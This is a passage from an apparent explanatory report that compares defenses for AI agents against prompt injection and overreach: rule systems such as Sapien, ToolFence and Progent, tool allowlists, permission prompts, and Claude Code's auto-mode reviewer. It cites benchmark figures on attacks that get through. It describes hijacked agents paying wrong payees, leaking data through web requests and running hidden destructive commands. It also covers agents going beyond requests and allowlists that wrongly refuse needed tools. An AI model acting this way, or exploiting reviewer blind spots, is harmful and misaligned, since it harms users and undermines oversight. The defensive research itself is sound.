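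In its strictest form, the rule permits a payment if and only if the recipient sent exactly that amount in one of the past week's transactions, as returned by the bank's tool. If the only transactions were €40 from Ana and €15 from a colleague, the agent can pay €40 to Ana or €15 to the colleague. Ordinary code makes the comparison, so a persuasive description can't get any other payment approved.

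An attacker can still add to T by sending Luis money, but someone who sends one cent can get only one cent back, as long as the rule checks the recipient and the amount against the same transaction. If it checked them separately, the sender of one cent could receive Ana's €40, because both the sender and the amount would appear somewhere in the list.

Text from outside can influence the values that Sapien compares, but it can't change the rules, with one deliberate exception. If Luis asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, nobody can write sensible rules until the agent has read the page. Sapien first permits only the call that fetches the page, then has the model write further rules from the page's text. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore obtain permissions, although they could equally well have added a task to the list.

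Some conditions can't be checked by comparing values, such as whether an email fairly summarizes a document. For these, Sapien asks a language model a yes-or-no question. Hostile text in the document may cause the model to answer wrongly, but the fixed rules about the tool and the recipient still apply, so the error can't permit an email to anyone else.

### What remains possible for a hijacked agent

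Most security tests plant hostile instructions and count how often the agent obeys. A low count may mean that the rules are good or that the model is hard to fool. To measure only the rules, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely. For each pairing of a task with an attacker's goal, they checked whether the rules allowed any series of calls that would achieve the goal. They trusted the model that writes the initial rules, but assumed that every yes-or-no question got the answer the attacker wanted and that rules written from text the attacker could alter permitted everything.

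If the rules forbade a tool that the attack needed, the researchers counted the attack as blocked. Otherwise they replayed a known attack where they had one, and used an AI agent to search for a way past the rules. They judged the remaining cases by hand. The search may have missed some routes, so the results don't prove that an attack is impossible.

The researchers tested Sapien on two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings, which gave 949 pairs of task and attack. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks in 32 applications. It has no attacks, so the researchers wrote 212 that misuse the tools each task needs. They ran some or all of each collection with four models from Google and Anthropic, and compared Sapien with a tool allowlist that a model wrote for each task.

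| Test | Attacks per model | Ruled out by tool allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

A simple list of permitted tools stops most attacks on AgentDojo, because many of the attackers' goals there require a tool unrelated to the user's task, and a list written for the task leaves that tool out. Depending on the model, the list still lets through 125 to 164 of the 949 attacks, compared with 46 to 65 for Sapien. On Toolathlon, where the attacks use the same tools as the task, the list stops only about a third of them. An attacker who knows which tools an assistant has will probably choose goals that need only the task's own tools, so the Toolathlon figures seem the better guide to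 a deliberate attack.

Sapien still let through 75 of the 212 Toolathlon attacks. One attack goal was to make an agent compiling job interview feedback change a rejection into a strong recommendation. The agent has to write the feedback file, and code that checks the file's name can't detect a dishonest summary. Attacks that depended on meaning in this way made up 84% of those that got through on Toolathlon and 82.1% on AgentDojo. Most of the others on AgentDojo were possible because Sapien usually lets agents read freely, including web pages at addresses the attacker chose. The rest on Toolathlon succeeded because the rules were looser than necessary, for example by naming a folder instead of a file.

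The rules only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no rules, and agents with a tool allowlist finished up to two fewer. On Toolathlon's 20-task sample, agents under Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts, against 45 without rules. Some failures came from rules written for the wrong wording. In one task, the request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel's name in the database was "London Luxury".

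A more specific list can also refuse fewer actions. On Toolathlon, agents with a tool allowlist generally completed fewer tasks than agents under Sapien. A tool allowlist must either permit a tool for every use or withhold it, so a cautious author will withhold a tool that could be misused. In an AgentDojo task with an emailed to-do list, the model that wrote the tool allowlist left out the email tool because the request did not mention sending email and the tool could leak data. The task failed because one of the to-do items required a reply. Sapien's rules allowed the agent to reply, but only to the person who had written.

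The larger drawback is the added time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without rules. AgentDojo's shorter tasks took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without. The difference is mostly the minute or so it takes to write the rules. This delay hardly matters for a refund that Luis expects the next day, but it would be irritating when he asks what time his train leaves.

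Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien can be no more precise than the request. "Handle my inbox" produces wide rules, and if two people called Bob have written, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either. The model that writes the rules can also make mistakes, and the system does not question a request that the user got wrong. Sapien also depends on narrow tools. It is easy to check the recipient of a payment, but a tool that runs any program it receives has the program as its only argument, and no simple test shows what that program will do. The researchers turned off such a tool in Toolathlon for all the agents they compared. Sapien therefore does not help with Luis's editable test files, for which he still needs the operating system's limits.

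### When the owner doesn't name the payee

Other researchers have concentrated on attacks that change only the recipient and leave the tool the same. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. Its system records where each sensitive value must come from. If Luis asks the agent to pay a stated amount to the recipient in a particular bill, the software accepts an account number from that bill and refuses one from a message. In AgentDojo tests with the model Qwen3-max, the system reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% and the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2.0 percentage points. Unlike the worst-case analysis of Sapien, this test used a model that resisted most of the attacks by itself.

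ToolFence's rule would not protect Luis from the doctored invoice, because the false account number is in the file he told the agent to use. Someone has to decide which sources may supply a payee. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested two approaches on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a small open-weight model. One was Progent, an earlier system that has a model write rules for each request. Progent cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%. Three quarters of the attacks that still succeeded came from two tasks, "pay the bill, like last month" and a request to pay a bill in a named file. Neither request gives an account number, so the rules Progent derived from them could not specify the recipient.

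The other approach was a permanent rule that money may go only to accounts the user has named or that already appear in the transaction history. The rule reduced attack success to zero, but it also blocked the legitimate payment of the bill in the file because the bill's account number appeared nowhere else. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent paid the wrong person, which the rule allowed because that person was already in the history. Agents completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks under the permanent rule, 62.5% under Progent, and 79.2% with neither. With only 16 tasks, the difference between the permanent rule and Progent could be due to chance.

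The permanent rule is the better choice for Luis's invoice. It blocks the false account and makes him add each new supplier by hand, when he might notice something wrong. This would rarely be necessary for a household that pays the same dozen bills every month, but it would be a frequent burden for a business that takes on new suppliers every week.

### How much a plain list of tools achieves

Many owners will never install anything as elaborate as Sapien, but they can give an agent a short list of tools for each task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compares several such lists on AgentDojo. In the simplest, a filter that comes with AgentDojo, a model reads the task before the agent starts and picks the tools the agent will need. The filter reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7%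 of its ordinary tasks, against 67.1% without the filter. The difference in task completion is well within the margin of error, so the filter does not seem to hinder ordinary work.

Shavit's own allowlist left about 10% of attacks successful and blocked at least one step in 16.2% of ordinary tasks. The 16.2% probably overstates how many tasks would fail, because Shavit replayed recorded runs, in which the agent couldn't look for another way to finish after a refusal. The replay may also overstate the protection for the same reason.

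Letting the agent freely use tools that only read the owner's own data reduced the share of blocked tasks to 8.8% without letting any more attacks reach their harmful step. However, exempting the tool for fetching web pages from the strictest set of rules raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out even though the tool looks like it only reads.

The recordings came from a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024. When Shavit ran a newer model, gpt-5.2, on ten tasks with two attacks each, it followed none of the 20 injected instructions. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, but the older model's 45.7% clearly doesn't describe current agents, so the filter's advantage in everyday use would be much smaller than 39 percentage points.

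The share of successful attacks that a list stops should depend less on the model's age. Shavit's figures imply that the filter stopped about 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and Shavit's own list about 78%. Tiffany and colleagues found 83% to 87% for tool allowlists on the same tasks, using a different method and lists written by much newer models. A list of tools for the task will therefore probably stop four or five of every six AgentDojo attacks that fool a current agent, but far fewer if the permitted tools can already do what the attacker wants.

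## The cost of refusing, and what blocklists are still good for

A short list of allowed tools stops most AgentDojo attacks, but it sometimes also refuses a tool that the owner's task needs. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in five systems that decide whether an agent's tool call may run. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they tested each system on calls the task needed and calls it didn't, and recorded which it allowed. They also had agents attempt the tasks with and without each system.

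Two of the systems have a model write rules for each task. Progent updates its rules as results come in, while AC4A writes them once, before the agent starts. With the same model writing the rules, Progent left about 10% of the unneeded calls open and AC4A about 11%, when more harmful calls were given more weight. Agents completed 87.6% of the tasks both with and without Progent, but AC4A cut completion from 85.6% to 50.5%.

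One wrong refusal can make a whole task fail. If a task needs five calls and a system wrongly refuses each with 5% probability, about 23% of such tasks will fail.

Lists also take work to maintain. Somebody has to notice that a task needs a new program, website or supplier and decide whether to permit it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring. If 200 employees each need one new entry a month, and an administrator spends ten minutes on each request, the requests would take about 33 hours a month. That leaves out the time people spend waiting and the work of removing old entries.

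### Forbidden first, then permitted, then ask

Most agents reduce these problems by asking the user about anything the lists don't settle. They usually check prohibitions first, then permissions, and ask only if neither applies. Docker's system uses the same order, which Chen and Lin also describe. Suppose Luis forbids his programming agent to open his password folder, permits it to search files, and writes no other rules. The agent can search his project without asking, but it has to ask before it installs a program. If it tries to search the password folder, the software refuses, even though Luis has permitted searching.

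Products differ in how they treat rules that explicitly require the agent to ask first. Suppose Luis allows every command of Git, a tool that records versions of code, but adds a rule that the agent must ask before it publishes anything. Claude Code checks such rules before permissions, according to Anthropic, so it would still ask Luis. Docker checks permissions first, so the agent would publish without asking. OpenAI's Codex applies the strictest matching rule, so it would also ask. Anyone who moves their rules from one agent to another should check how the new one handles such conflicts.

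When prohibitions override permissions, a broad prohibition can block harmless commands too. If a Claude Code user forbids every command of a cloud provider's tool, the program also blocks the command that lists stored files, even if the user has specifically permitted it. To get that command back, the user has to replace the broad prohibition with several narrow ones, and may forget one.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

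Requests for permission protect the owner only if someone reads them. The usual evidence that people don't is Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode gives that figure in a single sentence and doesn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97% and acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

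Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one of them is harmful. A careful user reads them all and refuses the harmful one, plus six others because she wants the work done differently. A careless user refuses seven at random without reading any. Both approve 93% of requests, but the careless user has a 93% chance of approving the harmful one.

Let a be the share of harmless requests that a user approves, and b the share of harmful ones. The overall approval rate in this example is 0.99a + 0.01b, so raising b from 0 to 1 raises the overall rate by only one percentage point. We can therefore estimate a closely from the 93% approval rate, but we learn almost nothing about b, which is the number that matters for security. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything.

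Measuring b requires planting harmful requests, and Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A user who refused 13.6% of harmful requests and met one on each of 20 working days would approve about 17 of them.

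The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change in its product. A programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the low stakes don't explain the drop within sessions, because they were the same throughout. The drop is good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many of them.

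People can do better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. They had only 18 decisions to make, and the software described each action in plain language, with the recipient or amount.

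Programmers often get much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

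An allowlist can shorten that queue. If 80 of the 100 daily requests are for routine commands the user has already permitted, the user has to review only the other 20. At 15 seconds each, they take five minutes instead of 25, and the harmful request is one in 20 instead of one in 100. This works only if the allowlist doesn't permit the harmful request.

### How tired users widen their lists

Users who get too many permission prompts often take the more dangerous step of clicking "don't ask again" or writing a wildcard permission that also covers similar commands. The programs that trigger the most prompts tend to be the most versatile. A programming agent, for example, constantly uses interpreters, which run code written in a particular language, so users soon get tired of approving them. But permission to run an interpreter covers any code in that language, so it turns the allowlist back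 into a default-allow rule, much as a bare wildcard does.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters that it considers essentially equivalent. These may be shares of all users or only of those who had written rules, but either way a large minority had given up much of their protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

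Codex suggests a rule that would allow later commands with the same opening words. OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. Commands that match an accepted rule run outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt.

Software should not take repeated approval as a sign that the user wants a permanent rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests having prompts show whether the user can undo an action, which would help tired people decide which requests to read closely. A permission that expires at the end of the session would also limit the damage from a hasty click.

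Having people write their rules before they were tired worked badly in Yan's study. Another group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with nearly 60% in the group that decided on each action individually.

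The reason isn't clear, but people who have written rules may assume that whatever reaches them has already passed a check. The study can't settle this because Yan compared whole designs, and some later recruits were assigned only to the group with rules. A third group, for whom a model handled the safest actions and asked about ten, blocked 53.9%. Fewer questions did not make people more careful here, although 18 questions may be too few to tire anyone.

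### A model that reviews each request

In auto mode, a model reviews actions in place of a tired user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, interactive sessions started in it on every plan.

Anthropic allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project without review. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text of web pages and files. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't influence it.

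Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, the reviewer missed 17% and blocked only 0.4%. The user with 100 requests a day would see about two false alarms in a five-day week, and the daily harmful request would get through roughly once in six days. The tired tester in Anthropic's study would approve that request about six days out of seven.

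The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

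In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues tested the same weakness by giving Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Edits inside the project, which the reviewer never sees, made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks.

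In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested commands whose text doesn't reveal the harm they can do. The same build command may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command started a tool that secretly destroyed a file, and paired each with a harmless version. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result shows a limit of the design more than the performance of Anthropic's product.

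Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, then gives the reviewing model a short report on the files the command changed and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer objects, the software restores the earlier state. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the same reviewer saw the whole conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8% of the twins. This approach only works for effects that software can undo, so it would not help Luis with a bank payment. The tests also did not include an attacker who tried to detect the isolated copy.

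| Test of auto mode | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% of dangerous actions | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% of dangerous commands | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | 81% overall, 70.3% of those the reviewer judged | 31.9% of those the reviewer judged |
| Sharma and colleagues, calls a task did not need | 30%, weighted by harm | 1.3% to 2.5% of calls the task was entitled to |
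| Wu and colleagues, harm hidden in a tool | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of harmless twins |

The rows measure different things, so an average would mean little. Sharma and colleagues count any unneeded call that a system allows as a miss, even if it would do little damage. A list of the tool names that each task needs left 35.5% open on their measure, only slightly more than auto mode did. Auto mode probably did little better because its reviewer looks for signs of danger. It checks an action against more than twenty block rules, then against exceptions and the user's intent, so an action that is merely unnecessary often passes. In effect, auto mode is closer to a blocklist based on meaning than to an allowlist. It lowered agents' task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

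Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But the average success rate against its latest models without auto mode was 0.09%, so the models themselves provided nearly all of this protection. Willison would like to see more independent confirmation.

The evidence suggests that the model is a better judge than someone who would otherwise click through hundreds of prompts. A person who reads a clear description is still the better judge of a payment or deletion that can't be undone, and a rule that limits the payee or the folder is better than either.

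### Where a blocklist is the right tool

A blocklist fails when outsiders can keep producing items its author hasn't seen. It is still useful in several common situations where outsiders can't do this or the owner has no better option.

One use of a blocklist is to take back a permission. Suppose Luis approved a colleague who has since left on bad terms. Deleting the colleague's allowlist entry may not be enough, because the software may hold approvals in more than one place, or a rule for a whole chat room may still admit the account. If the software checks the blocklist first, one entry there overrides all of these. The colleague could easily open a new account, but it wouldn't be on the allowlist. If Luis has approved a whole room, however, he still has to watch who joins it.

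Another is an absolute prohibition, which protects owners from the agent and from approvals they give when tired. NVIDIA recommends that companies forbid access to critical files outside the project in a way that neither a user's allowlist nor a manual approval can override. The operating system should enforce this prohibition, because a list of forbidden commands would miss too many ways to reach the files. Auto mode has a similar category of hard denials, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

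Yan's participants rarely chose "never", but those rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, whereas participants approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The study gives little evidence of how often "never" rules block required actions, because 10 of the 16 rules concerned private information, which none of the required actions needed. A rule against all spending would also block purchases that the household wants.

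Blocklists are also useful within a broad permission. If Luis lets his research assistant visit nearly the whole web, blocking known scam sites can't give it any new access and removes some of the danger, although lists of these sites are slow to include new scams. The same reasoning applies to a shop's bot, since the shop loses almost nothing by blocking an abusive customer.

A blocklist is quick to set up. In an interview with Help Net Security in November 2026, Vinay Thakker called a short list of hard denials "a reasonable first step" for a team that is new to agents. For an agent with a command line, he would then write the policy as an allowlist. On its first day, the team could block access to password files and changes to live systems. It could then record which commands its agents use and build the allowlist from that record.

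Thakker's own policy lets the agent run a project's build, test and formatting tools and edit the project's files, but the agent must ask before running any other command. The policy also forbids the agent outright from opening files that hold secrets, changing its own rules or merging its own code. He wants the version-control system, the firewall and the identity system to enforce some of these limits, so that they hold even if the agent gets around its command policy.
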